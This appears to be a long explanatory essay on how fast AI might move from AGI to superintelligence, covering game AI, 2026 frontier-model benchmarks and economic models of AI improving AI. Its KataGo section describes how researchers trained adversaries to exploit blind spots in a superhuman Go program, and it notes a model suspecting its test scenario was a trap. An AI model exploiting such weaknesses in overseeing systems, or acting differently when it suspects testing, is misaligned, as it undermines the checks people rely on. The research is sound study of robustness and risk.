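Self-play avoids the limits of imitation because the opponent improves as fast as the player. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess, shogi and Go this way, and within hours of starting from random play it was stronger than any human.

People disagree about whether those hours count as the time it took to cross the human range. *How Broad is the Human Cognitive Spectrum?*, an online discussion, says they don't, because the first programs as good as a weak human player had appeared decades earlier, but concedes that the hours may be more useful for forecasting. Researchers took decades to invent a method that then produced a champion in hours. The hours are the better guide to what follows the first AGI if the method that produces it can also go well beyond the human level, but the decades are the better guide if superintelligence needs another invention.

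Self-play also looks a little like Good's loop of machines building smarter machines, but only the program's play improves. DeepMind's researchers designed the learning method, and AlphaZero never changed it.

### How wide is the human range?

Yudkowsky has argued that a village idiot and Einstein are close together on any scale that also includes mice, because all human brains are nearly identical. If so, AI should pass from one to the other quickly. AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* compares this idea with AI's progress on particular tasks, and the group later measured how long AI took to cross the human range in more tasks.

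| Task | Start | End | Years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chess | Beginner | Better than the best player | about 49 |
| English draughts | Beginner | About equal to the champion | about 38 |
| Go | Beginner | Better than the best player | over 30 |
| StarCraft | Beginner | Strong professional | about 20 |
| Detecting diabetic eye disease | Just below expert | Expert | about 10 |
| Classifying photographs | Untrained person | Trained person | 3 |
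| *Jeopardy!* | Weaker champion | Better than the best champion | 2 to 3 |

The board games count against Yudkowsky's picture. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* dates the crossing from a program that IBM's Arthur Samuel demonstrated on television in 1956 to a drawn series against the world champion in 1994. For StarCraft, a video game in which players command armies in real time, AI Impacts (2020) dates the end of the crossing to 2018, when DeepMind's AlphaStar beat a strong professional. A year later, AlphaStar could still beat only 99.8% of human players, according to Fortune's *Artificial intelligence can now beat nearly everyone at video game Starcraft 2* (2019).

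Classifying photographs is the best example of a narrow human performance range, but the evidence is thin. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (AI Impacts, 2020) bases its untrained standard on five people who tried the task, and its trained standard on one person who had practised and got 5.1% wrong. Programs' error rate fell from 15.3% in 2012 to 4.5% in 2015. Hardly anyone practises sorting photographs into a thousand categories, so the task has no equivalent of a chess champion, and such a person might have stayed ahead of programs for longer.

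The eye disease figures suggest that programs don't always move quickly through the top of the human range. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in diabetic retinopathy* found that programs started just below the experts and took about ten years to match them.

Slate Star Codex's *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017) asks why people with such similar brains differ so much in ability. One answer from AI Impacts is that harmful mutations keep making some brains work less well. Breaking a random part of a machine makes it worse, but doesn't show how hard it would be to build a better one. On this view, the variation among people is weak evidence about AI in either direction. AI Impacts also warns that its best examples are board games, and that general intelligence might behave differently, partly because it may depend less on practice.

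### From professional to far beyond the champion

The closest equivalent in a game to the interval between AGI and superintelligence is the time a program takes to go from professional strength to a commanding lead over the champion, say ten-to-one odds of winning. The time from beginner to champion is probably the wrong measure, because an AGI wouldn't start as a beginner.

Chess programs on ordinary computers took about 20 years to rise from a rating of 2200 to 400 points above Carlsen's record, from about 1994 to about 2014, assuming ratings rose in a straight line between the known dates. The comparable rise in Go took about two years, from the Fan Hui match to AlphaGo Zero. Both estimates are rough, but they differ by a factor of ten, so citing only one game can make the interval look long or short.

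Neither chess nor Go programs needed a single huge leap to advance. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* measures jumps by how many years of earlier progress they equal. By that measure, chess had a jump of slightly over five years in 2007. Across all technologies, jumps of more than ten years seem to be rare, and AI Impacts had verified only about five. It had not checked whether AlphaZero was one. The group finds the arguments for a large jump near AGI unconvincing but treats the question as open. Even without a large jump, the interval between AGI and superintelligence could be short, because smooth progress can also be fast.

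### The program that beat KataGo

By 2022 the best Go programs were far stronger than any human in ordinary play. Wang and colleagues then trained another program, which they called an adversary, solely to beat KataGo. It learned by playing a fixed copy of KataGo, and it could use KataGo's network to predict the replies. Their first adversary won by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. The researchers blocked this tactic and trained again.

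The second adversary led KataGo into building a large ring of connected stones and then captured it. It won 97% of games against KataGo when KataGo was set to play much better than the best humans. When KataGo searched ten million positions before every move, which takes over an hour on a powerful home computer, the adversary still won 72%. Training the adversary took about 14% as much computing as training KataGo.

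The adversary plays Go so poorly that amateurs beat it easily, but people can copy its method. One of the researchers, a Go expert, studied its games and then won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server, without help from a computer. He won even after giving the bot nine free stones, a head start that would make a human professional almost unbeatable. Other people have since used the method against several other leading Go programs.

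KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting a small share of its practice games from positions with such rings. A version trained this way won all 50 of its test games against the original adversary. After further training, the adversary won 47% of games, even when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences:

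- **More practice with rings.** A KataGo network from May 2024 had more than twice as much of this practice, yet it lost 56% of games to a new adversary while searching 65,536 positions per move. A different adversary beat the December 2023 network without using rings, by getting it to give away two stones for no reason.
- **Repeated attack and defence.** The researchers alternately trained an attacker and a defender for nine rounds. The final defender could beat all the earlier attackers, but a new one, trained with less than 5% of the defender's computing, won 81% of games when the defender searched 512 positions.
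- **A different kind of network.** They replaced KataGo's network with a vision transformer, which processes the board in another way. It lost 78% of games to a ring attack.

These defences did make attacks harder. The new attacker's win rate fell from 81% to 4% when the defender searched 4,096 positions. The newest KataGo network in these tests dates from May 2024, so the tests don't show whether current versions have the same weakness.

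### Why a superhuman player makes beginner's mistakes

In Go, a player captures a group of stones by filling all the empty points next to it, so a strong player must know how many of those points a group has left. A comment in *Go has been un-solved*, an online discussion, suggests that KataGo's network learned a shortcut in which each stone passes a count to its neighbours. This works in more than 99.9% of cases. But when the stones form a ring, the count can go all the way round and include the same points twice, so a group in danger looks safe. In games it lost to the adversary, KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% until shortly before the end, often until one move before the capture.

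The commenter was only a little over 70% confident in this, and blamed both the design of the network and a shortage of examples. The vision transformer's defeat suggests that the original design isn't the main cause. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is, because an opponent with the same blind spot never exploits it.

A flaw of this kind barely affects a program's rating. If dangerous rings appear in one ordinary game in a thousand, a program that misjudges every one of them loses at most 0.1% of its games because of the flaw. But an opponent who builds rings on purpose can use the flaw to win almost every game. So KataGo can be superhuman against ordinary opponents and still lose to a person who knows this strategy.

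People who hope to control a superintelligence could take only a little comfort from this. KataGo couldn't learn during the contest, and the researchers could practise against a copy for as long as they liked and needed a machine to find the weakness. As far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited it in the roughly three years people had been using KataGo. The experiments give more reason to doubt that AI systems will become reliable simply by becoming more capable, although Wang and colleagues acknowledge that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable.

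### What general intelligence shares with a game

Self-play worked in chess and Go because the rules are exact, a computer can simulate a game with little computation, and the result is clear. Hassabis told Fast Company Middle East that games are a small version of something important in real life that people can practise many times. Much of real life can't be practised that way.

Mathematics is close to chess and Go, since software can check a proof. But the software can't determine which theorems are worth proving, and there is no opponent whose growing strength keeps the problems at the right difficulty. Programming is a little less like these games. Tests are easy to run, but a program can pass all of them and still not do what the customer wanted.

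In biology nobody knows all the rules, so a simulation can be wrong in ways that only a slow experiment reveals. Management is harder still because it doesn't allow the repeated practice that AlphaZero's method needs. A chief executive may wait three years for the result of one strategy, which could be due to luck, and can't replay those years with a different choice.

Some researchers think machines can learn from experience far outside games. David Silver, who led the AlphaGo work, now runs Ineffable Intelligence, a company that aims to build systems that learn beyond the limits of human data. Sovereign AI (2026), a British government investment programme, announced in April 2026 that it was backing the company, but this backing is not evidence that the idea works.

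Even where machines overtake people, their lead may vary by task. The blog post *We're Finding Out What Humans are Bad At* argues that computers beat us by less at chess than at multiplication because chess rewards a kind of pattern recognition that human brains do fairly well. The lead could be smaller still at judging character or negotiating.

AI research, which matters most for Good's argument, is somewhere between Go and biology in how easily new ideas can be tested. Software can measure whether a new training method reduces errors, but large experiments are slow and, unlike the result of a Go game, a score can be misleading.

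## GPT-6 Astra and other frontier models of 2026

The strongest AI models of 2026 attempt nearly every kind of mental work, so they are much closer to AGI than any chess or Go program. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, and Anthropic followed on 9 November with two models, described in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Fable 5.2 leads two indexes that each combine many tests. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* ranks it first of 74 models, with a score of 65. *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, by the blogger thezvi, reports a score of 173.4 on an index from the research group Epoch AI, ahead of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 169.8.

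These totals can hide weaknesses, so they can't show whether superhuman ability is arriving before generality. The separate results suggest that today's models are much better at some tasks than others.

### Proofs that nobody has fully understood

Models exceed experts most clearly in mathematics. OpenAI reports that Astra scores 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level problems whose answers software can check. A score that high leaves the test little room to show further improvement, so results on problems that no person had solved are now more informative.

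The most famous of these problems is the Riemann hypothesis. It concerns the zeta function, whose zeros determine how evenly the prime numbers lie along the number line. Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859 that all of these zeros, apart from one well-understood series, have a real part of exactly ½. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, posted a proof that he had found with the company's model Claude. He posted it as about 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which software can check every step of an argument. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* reported that he gave no human-readable version.

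A file can pass a Lean check without proving the intended conjecture, because it might state a slightly different, easier theorem or the checking software might have a bug. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities, describes how volunteers addressed both problems within a day. Experts had already vetted a statement of the hypothesis for Mathlib, Lean's mathematical library, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched it exactly. Several checkers, written in different programming languages, then accepted the proof. Two of these checkers have formal proofs that they can't accept a false proof, assuming standard set theory.

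Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* points out that Lean's checker applies fixed logical rules literally, whereas an AI model is statistical. The two are therefore unlikely to make the same mistake, so using Lean to check a model's work is not circular.

On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic published a version of about 76,000 lines, according to Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026). Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo finished checking it the next day and found no errors. Alpöge admitted he had been joking about a written version of more than 250,000 pages, a figure newspapers had repeated.

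Software has checked the proof far more thoroughly than people have understood it. Rubinstein's explanation had reached 265 pages by 22 November and still lacked readable proofs of several intermediate results. Holtz's *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (2026) gives a short derivation but leaves a key arithmetic bound unproved. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for a solution, still listed the problem as unsolved on 22 November, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026). Its rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians, so the listing isn't a sign of doubt.

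Other mathematical claims from 2026 have been checked to different degrees. In July Alpöge announced that Anthropic's best model had found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, an 87-year-old claim about when a map built from polynomials has an inverse of the same kind. In September OpenAI announced a proof that, under the Navier–Stokes equations, a fluid's speed can become infinite in finite time if an outside force pushes it. In October OpenAI released hundreds of results at once.

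| Claim | Verification |
| --- | --- |
| Riemann hypothesis | Several independent checkers accept it, but no complete readable proof exists |
| Navier–Stokes with an outside force | A version exists in Lean |
| Counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture | Anybody can test a counterexample by direct calculation |
| OpenAI's October manuscripts | Many have Lean proofs, and OpenAI warned that the others could contain errors |
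| Cycle double cover conjecture, about networks | OpenAI's own report that its model GPT-5.6 Sol solved it |
| Two problems in the physics of black holes | Anthropic's own report that Fable 5.2 solved them |

It's harder to say how much of the Riemann proof was Claude's work, because Alpöge hasn't published his prompts or the amount of computing he used. Hindustan Times' *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI* concludes that Claude wasn't working autonomously, since Alpöge had spent years preparing for the problem and steered the model. But Alpöge wrote that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line", and he doesn't yet understand all of the proof. If Claude did the hardest technical steps better than a leading specialist could, it was superhuman at those steps, even if a person still had to choose the direction.

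The proof also draws on an unusual range of mathematics. Zador's *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof* used software to sort five Lean proofs into 35 fields, and the Riemann proof spread across the most, with the equivalent of 12. Zador isn't a mathematician and warns that the sorting was automatic, so the number is rough. He adds that the proof needed no new kind of mathematics, as far as mathematicians can yet tell. The proof is therefore consistent with the "abstraction barrier" of Genewein and colleagues, the idea that models may recombine human concepts without inventing fundamentally new ones. But recombination was enough to solve a problem that mathematicians had failed to solve for 167 years. In October Terence Tao, one of the world's leading mathematicians, had suggested that humans and AI together might make progress on it around 2050.

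### Cyber tests

Astra's results in cybersecurity are strong but hard to compare with what experts can do. The programmer Simon Willison lists the scores that OpenAI published: 100% on ExploitBench, 42.4% on ExploitGym and 99.2% within four attempts on a test of working out how compiled software operates. The ExploitGym score is far below the maximum, so the perfect score on ExploitBench doesn't show that Astra has mastered the field.

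Even the improvement on ExploitBench is uncertain. Willison reports a score of 78.5% for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, but according to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, OpenAI's launch page first listed Sol at 5.5% and later at 11.5%. The higher figure came from a reasoning level that customers couldn't buy.

Real software provides better evidence. Live Science's *Elon Musk and Sam Altman claim we've reached the AI singularity* notes that Anthropic's Project Glasswing found thousands of previously undetected security flaws. This suggests that models can now search far more code than human experts can, though it doesn't show that they outperform the best experts at every part of the job.

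### One model, two scores

ARC-AGI-3 consists of small video games without instructions. A player has to explore, work out the rules and the goal, and then win. The score compares the player's number of actions with a human baseline, so it rewards learning a game quickly as well as finishing it. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7% in one test and 99.9% in another.

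The model was the same each time, but the harness was different. A harness is the software that connects a model to a task and controls what the model can see. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, uses its Standard harness in the same way for every company's model. This harness carries forward only the notes that the model chooses to write between moves. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI built for its own models to keep the model's private reasoning from one move to the next, and replaces the record with a summary when it gets too long.

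OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes what its researchers found when they studied Sol's poor results in July. The official harness discarded Sol's private reasoning after every action. Sol could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the thinking behind them, so it had to work out the game again each time. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages. Keeping the reasoning and summarising the history raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%, with about a sixth as much output.

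Astra gained even more from the Provider Adapter:

| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra did better on the lowest setting with its reasoning memory intact than on the highest setting without it. The 99.9% run also cost less, at $18,817 compared with $26,098.

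The fair comparison between Astra and Sol is 62.7% to 7.8%, because both scores come from the Standard harness. TNW admits that it, like other outlets, had compared Sol's 7.8% with Astra's 99.9%, which came from a different harness. The 99.9% is a better guide to what a customer can get from Astra, since the Standard harness discards the model's thoughts after each move, and a person who forgot theirs would also play badly. ARC Prize still believes that a future AGI should be able to succeed with the Standard harness. The gap between harnesses is already narrowing, as Fable 5.2 scored 79% with the Standard harness and 97.7% with its provider's.

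Before the test launched, ARC Prize had expected that people would still need fewer actions than AI models. With the Provider Adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the median successful human on 96% of levels. That is good evidence that models can learn unfamiliar rules, which sceptics had long considered a serious weakness of AI. However, the games have fixed rules and definite goals, and ARC Prize says it isn't claiming that Astra is AGI. The harness's memory also covers only a single game, so it doesn't enable Astra to get better at a job over months.

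### Where the models fall short

Fable 5.2 is good at operating a computer but unreliable. On OSWorld 2.1, a test of computer use, thezvi reports that it scored 89% with partial credit and 55% under strict scoring. A strict score of about 56% would be expected if each task had five parts and the model had an independent 89% chance of getting each part right (0.89^5 ≈ 0.56). The strict score is more useful to an employer who needs the whole task done correctly.

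Results are much worse on some professional work. Fable 5.2 scores 7.2% on the Legal Agent Benchmark, and Astra scores 8.6%. On AutomationBench, which tests business workflows, Gemini 4 Carbon leads with only 53.9%, according to the Hindustan Times article *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*.

Time horizons express the same problem in hours. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, estimates the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, that a model completes at a given success rate. The 80% horizon is shorter than the 50% horizon, and a simple model shows how large the gap can be. Suppose that an AI is equally likely to make a fatal mistake in every minute of a task. If its 50% horizon is *H*, its chance of completing a task of length *t* is

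0.5^(*t*/*H*)

Its 80% horizon is then about 0.32*H*, and its 99% horizon about 0.014*H*. An AI with a 50% horizon of ten hours would have an 80% horizon of just over three hours and a 99% horizon of under nine minutes. Real mistakes needn't follow this pattern, but the example shows why a model that can sometimes do a day's work may not be safe to leave alone for an hour.

Unreliability matters less when answers are easy to check. If a model solves a problem half the time and Lean can verify the proof, ten independent attempts give a 99.9% chance of at least one success. A lawyer has no equivalent of Lean and may have to read all ten drafts of a contract. This probably explains much of the contrast between the models' mathematics and their office work.

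There is also no quick way to check open-ended research. In July 2026, Kirgis and colleagues reported that human researchers had rejected both papers that AI agents produced on their research questions. Two papers are too few to estimate a failure rate, and newer models might do better.

Learning on the job may be the most important gap. The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?* quotes Bostrom comparing current models to "a brilliant and extremely well-educated recruit" for whom it is "always their first day at the job". Notes and summaries help, as they did in ARC-AGI-3, but they can't yet replace months of experience. On Vending-Bench, a simulation of running a small business for a year, Fable 5.2 struggled with memory and paid 40% more for its stock. It also suspected that suppliers and customers were traps set by the testers. The suspicion was justified, so this may be partly a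 fault of the test.

### Already here, and incremental

The economist Noah Smith wrote about the same models on his blog Noahpinion soon after the Jacobian result. He thinks that AGI or superintelligence, whichever name one prefers, "is certainly here". He observes that people still commute and collect their pay, and that neither employment nor productivity has changed dramatically. Smith quotes Clifford Sosin, who proposes talking to Claude Fable 5 for an hour, then to your ten smartest friends, and asking which is smarter. Sosin thinks most people missed the arrival of superintelligence "because it turned out to be kind of incremental".

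If they are right, superintelligence has arrived without an intelligence explosion. They suggest that greater intelligence may bring diminishing returns because the world limits what any mind can know. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, whom Smith also quotes, argue that many tasks have an "irreducible error". On this view, trained people already predict elections about as well as is possible, and a smarter machine can't remove the remaining error because it is due to chance.

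Chaotic systems show how severe the limit could be. If a small error in measuring such a system doubles every day, halving the initial error extends a useful forecast by one day. Making the measurement a thousand times more accurate adds only about ten days.

Low returns in political forecasting are a serious reason to doubt that a superintelligence could predict or control everything. But Sosin himself describes reasoning in well-behaved fields, including coding and mathematics, as "close to godlike". AI research depends heavily on both, so it could still progress rapidly. Smith also thinks running more copies of an AI could bring large gains, even if no copy becomes much smarter.

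The lack of economic change doesn't settle whether AGI is here either. It could mean that intelligence has diminishing returns, that businesses and governments are slow to adopt AI (an explanation Smith reports from the writer Ruxandra Teslo), or that the models lack abilities most jobs require. Sosin's test can't detect that last possibility, because an hour's conversation is too short to show whether a model can learn over a month.

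### Not here, because something essential is missing

Some executives have claimed more than Smith does. Musk and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, have said that the world has reached the singularity, the point at which people can no longer predict or control AI progress. The Week quotes the scientist Gary Marcus's reply that "we just are not actually there yet". Marcus also said that none of the executives had defined the term and that people can still switch the systems off. Jensen Huang declared in September that AGI had arrived, but he has also dismissed talk of the singularity as "made up".

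Marcus and the researcher Miles Brundage drew up ten tasks that an AGI should do as well as the best human experts. Live Science mentions writing an Oscar-worthy screenplay, drafting persuasive legal briefs without invented cases, and making Nobel-worthy discoveries. Most people would fail every task. A system could therefore fail this test and still meet Morris and colleagues' definition of Competent AGI, which requires only the performance of a median skilled adult. Marcus's objections also came before the Riemann proof, which is arguably a discovery of the required quality, although a human expert guided the work.

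Bostrom's objection has held up better because it concerns an ability that ordinary people have. Almost anyone can learn an employer's habits, remember last month's mistake and become more useful over a year. A system without that ability can't do the full range of mental work, even if it can prove many theorems. It's less clear that the gap will last. Better summaries and longer memories might gradually close it, or closing it might require a new training method.

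The neuroscientist Anil Seth thinks people will recognise a singularity only in hindsight. He told Live Science that from any point on an exponential curve, the future looks impossibly steep and the past looks flat. Feeling that we are at a turning point is therefore poor evidence that we are at one.

### No single ladder

Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter of the University of Sydney reject the question of whether machines have caught up with humans. In an article that The Week quotes, they wrote that there is "no single ladder that humans and machines are climbing", because AI vastly exceeds people at some tasks and is hopeless at others that any child can do. People are tempted to imagine a humanlike mind behind all of the results because AI's language is fluent.

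The evidence from 2026 supports Riemer and Peter's description. No single number sensibly combines a proof of the Riemann hypothesis with 7.2% on a legal test. But superintelligence doesn't require a single scale. If a machine greatly exceeded the best people at every task on a long and varied list, it would be far ahead of them however the tasks were weighted. Comparison is difficult while machines lead on some tasks and trail on others, but Riemer and Peter's argument is much weaker if machines eventually lead on nearly all of them.

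### Eight abilities out of ten

Suppose ten abilities together cover mental work, and in 2028 a hypothetical system called Lattice is a hundred times as fast as an expert at eight of them, with results at least as good. It is worse than people at the other two, learning on the job and noticing when a plan has gone wrong, and work that depends on these takes it four times as long as an expert. Second Thoughts' *Intermediate Superintelligence* explains that weaknesses can compound in this way, since a project takes four times as long if its plan has twice as many steps and each step takes twice as long.

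Lattice doubles its speed at the two weak abilities every two years. It reaches the human level at them in 2032, when it becomes an AGI, and is four times as fast as an expert in 2036. If a superintelligence needs only human-level speed at two of the ten abilities, Lattice becomes one in 2032 as well, and the interval between AGI and superintelligence is zero. If it must be at least four times as fast as experts at all ten, the interval is four years.

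Lattice might work on a project that would take an expert 100 days, 80 of which depend on the eight strong abilities and 20 on the two weak ones.

| Year | Days on the eight | Days on the two | Total days | Speed compared with an expert |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2028 | 0.8 | 80 | 80.8 | 1.2 times |
| 2032 | 0.8 | 20 | 20.8 | 4.8 times |
| 2036 | 0.8 | 5 | 5.8 | 17 times |

In 2028 Lattice is superhuman at most things but barely faster than an expert at the whole job. Making it infinitely fast at its eight strong abilities would save less than a day. All of the later improvement in the table comes from the two weak abilities, so a few weak abilities can limit speed on the whole job long after the others have passed the human level.

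A person could do the parts Lattice is weak at. In 2028, an expert working with Lattice would finish in 20.8 days, the same time Lattice would need alone in 2032. Alpöge and Claude seem to have divided their work in a similar way. For such a team, AGI wouldn't make a single project faster, but it would let a company run a thousand projects without finding a thousand experts. The calculation assumes that the weak parts can be separated from the rest. If every step depends on what Lattice should have learned the week before, a human colleague can't supply that learning in a separate 20 days, and Lattice's other abilities will be of limited use until its own learning improves.

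## Growth models of AI improving AI

A company with a thousand copies of a system like Lattice would probably put many of them to work on AI research. Progress would accelerate only if the copies made discoveries faster than new discoveries became harder to find. Economists already had models of these two opposing effects from years of studying them in farming, medicine and chipmaking. "Intelligence" has no agreed unit, so the models usually track software efficiency, which doubles when better methods achieve the same performance with half the computing power.

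### The simplest loop

Let *S* be software efficiency and *R* the total research effort so far, with both equal to 1 at the start. The simplest model assumes that

*S* = *R*^*r*

The exponent *r* measures the returns to research. It is the number of times software efficiency, *S*, doubles each time cumulative research, *R*, doubles. If *r* is 2, doubling cumulative research makes software four times as efficient. If *r* is 0.5, it makes software only 41% more efficient.

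Now suppose that AI systems take over all the research. More efficient software lets the company run more of them on the same chips, so *R* grows at a rate proportional to *S*. Each doubling of *S* needs 2^(1/*r*) times as much new effort as the one before, but twice as many AI researchers are there to supply it. It therefore takes

2^(1/*r*) ÷ 2 = 2^(1/*r* − 1)

times as long as the last one. That factor is below 1 when *r* is above 1, so progress speeds up. When *r* is below 1, progress slows down, even though the machines are still improving themselves.

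| Doubling of *S* | *r* = 2 | *r* = 1 | *r* = 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First | 6 months | 6 months | 6 months |
| Second | 4.2 months | 6 months | 12 months |
| Third | 3 months | 6 months | 24 months |
| Tenth | 8 days | 6 months | 256 years |
| First ten together | 20 months | 5 years | 511 years |

The first doubling takes six months in all three columns, so timing it wouldn't distinguish an explosion from a fizzle. With *r* = 2, the doublings get shorter so quickly that infinitely many fit into about 20 months, and efficiency reaches infinity, as intelligence did in Bostrom's accelerating case.

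No real system could follow that column to its end, because the thirtieth doubling would leave eleven minutes to think of an improvement, test it and build a successor. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, point out that training a frontier model can now take three months or more. Companies could shorten the wait by improving an existing model repeatedly instead of training a new one, but hardware speed is limited, and researchers have to solve some problems in sequence. Chan and colleagues also note that *r* must eventually fall below 1, because software will approach physical limits.

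Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, by the philosopher Toby Ord, shows that growth can't reach infinity in finite time unless the time each loop takes rapidly approaches zero. If each generation of AI takes at least a month to build, efficiency stays finite after any number of months. But it can still grow faster than exponentially, because each generation of researchers can exceed the last by a larger factor. Growth can therefore be explosive without becoming infinite. With *r* = 2, research is already running at ten times its original pace after about 18 months, when *S* has risen only a hundredfold.

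### How large is *r*?

Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, use a more general equation, which the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995:

growth rate of *S* = *θ* × *I*^*λ* ÷ *S*^*β*

Here *I* is the current amount of research effort and *θ* is a constant. *β* measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find as *S* rises. *λ* measures how much progress speeds up when more researchers work at the same time, and a value below 1 means they get in each other's way. The returns to research, *r*, are *λ*/*β*, and the simple loop above is the case where *λ* is 1.

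If effort and efficiency have both grown steadily for a long time, *r* is roughly the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort. Between 1948 and 2014, US productivity grew by 1.41% a year and research effort by 5.15%, which gives an *r* of about 0.27. A more careful statistical fit by Erdil and colleagues gives about 0.25. At that value, each doubling in the simple loop would take eight times as long as the last, and Thorstad would be right that the growing difficulty of finding ideas outweighs the growth of the workforce.

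Productivity across a whole economy is a poor guide to software, though, because a new algorithm doesn't need a new factory. Erdil and colleagues also studied software, including the chess engine Stockfish. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) interpret the results as making a value above 1 possible, though the evidence is imperfect and varies by type of software. According to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), both the work by Erdil and colleagues and a 2025 report by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson for Forethought, a research group, found that software progress doesn't accelerate by itself when the number of human researchers stays the same. Acceleration requires AI to add workers. Forethought's researchers think progress would then be more likely than not to accelerate, according to *Three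 Types of Intelligence Explosion*.

The most relevant estimates come from AI research itself. Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill put *r* between 1.2 and 1.9 in three subfields. In a note, Chan and colleagues report 90% ranges of 0.73 to 2.1, 0.38 to 2.7, and 1.07 to 3.2, so two of the three include values below 1, at which progress would fade. The widest range runs from each doubling taking three times as long as the last to each taking a third less time.

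More data of the same kind might not help much. Ho and Whitfill measured effort by counting the people who had published papers in a subfield, which misses anyone in a neighbouring field whose ideas were useful. Computing power also grew rapidly during those years, and some of the progress credited to researchers may have depended on that growth. If so, *r* would be lower once the growth stopped. But most estimates leave out improvements made after a model's initial training, and including these would raise *r*.

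### From seventeen months to forty-four

Chan and colleagues use Ho and Whitfill's estimates to calculate how fast an explosion might be. The averages across the three subfields are 1.40 for *λ* and 1.01 for *β*, so *r* is about 1.39. Software efficiency now doubles roughly every 4.5 months, and under full automation each doubling would take 76% as long as the last. After about 17 months, progress would be ten times faster than today.

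The value of *λ* in this calculation, 1.40, is suspicious. It implies that doubling the number of researchers would make progress 2.6 times faster, so each researcher would contribute more as the group grew. Chan and colleagues themselves warn that extra researchers may duplicate each other's work, and Whitfill and Wu assume that *λ* can't exceed 1.

Erdil and colleagues explain that *λ* is hard to measure because, when effort and results rise together, the data show the ratio of *λ* to *β* but very little about either one separately. In the American productivity figures, the two series have a correlation of 0.974, so 67 years of data are only about as informative as three independent observations for separating *λ* from *β*.

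The choice makes a large difference to the forecast. The table varies only *λ*, keeping *r* at 1.39 and the first doubling at 4.5 months.

| *λ* | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time until progress is ten times faster |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.4 | 76% | 17 months |
| 1 | 82% | 23 months |
| 0.5 | 91% | 44 months |

Progress accelerates in every row because *r* is always above 1. But a government would have more than twice as long to react in the last row as in the first, and that difference comes entirely from the number that the data constrain least.

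### Computing power as a second input

In the models so far, a company can always speed up research by adding researchers. But real AI researchers also need computing power to run experiments. If software improves while the number of chips stays the same, more and more AI researchers have to share a fixed amount of computing power for their experiments.

How much this matters depends on the elasticity of substitution, *σ*, which measures how easily one input can replace another. If wages rise by 1% relative to the price of computing, a cost-minimising company will raise its ratio of computing to labour by *σ*%. If *σ* is high, careful thought could replace many experiments, for instance by ruling out bad ideas before anyone tests them, whereas a low *σ* would make ideas of little use until they are tested.

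Whitfill and Wu combine the two inputs with a standard formula. If *K* is computing power for research, *L* is labour (human or artificial) and *γ* is the weight on computing, then

effort = [*γK*^((*σ*−1)/*σ*) + (1−*γ*)*L*^((*σ*−1)/*σ*)]^(*σ*/(*σ*−1))

When *σ* is 0.5, this simplifies to 1 ÷ (*γ*/*K* + (1−*γ*)/*L*). With equal weights and *K* fixed at 1, the first term in the brackets is a half, so effort can never exceed 2, however many researchers the company adds. At *σ* = 1 the formula becomes *K*^*γ* × *L*^(1−*γ*), which has no ceiling.

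| Increase in researchers | Effort if *σ* = 0.5 | Effort if *σ* = 1 | Effort if *σ* = 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 times | 1.8 times | 3.2 times | 4.3 times |
| 100 times | 1.98 times | 10 times | 30 times |
| 1 million times | 2 times | 1,000 times | 250,000 times |

A low *σ* can stop the acceleration even when *r* is well above 1. If research effort has reached its ceiling in the loop with *r* = 2, each doubling of *S* still needs 1.41 times as much new effort as the last, but the effort now arrives at a constant rate, so each doubling takes 41% longer than the last. Without the ceiling, each doubling would take 29% less time than the last.

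Whitfill and Wu work out what an explosion would require for different values of *σ*. If *σ* is above 1, *r* only needs to be above 1. If *σ* is exactly 1 and the weights are equal, *r* must be above 2. If *σ* is below 1, new ideas would have to become so much easier to find that even a fixed team of humans would eventually cause an explosion, which they consider fairly implausible.

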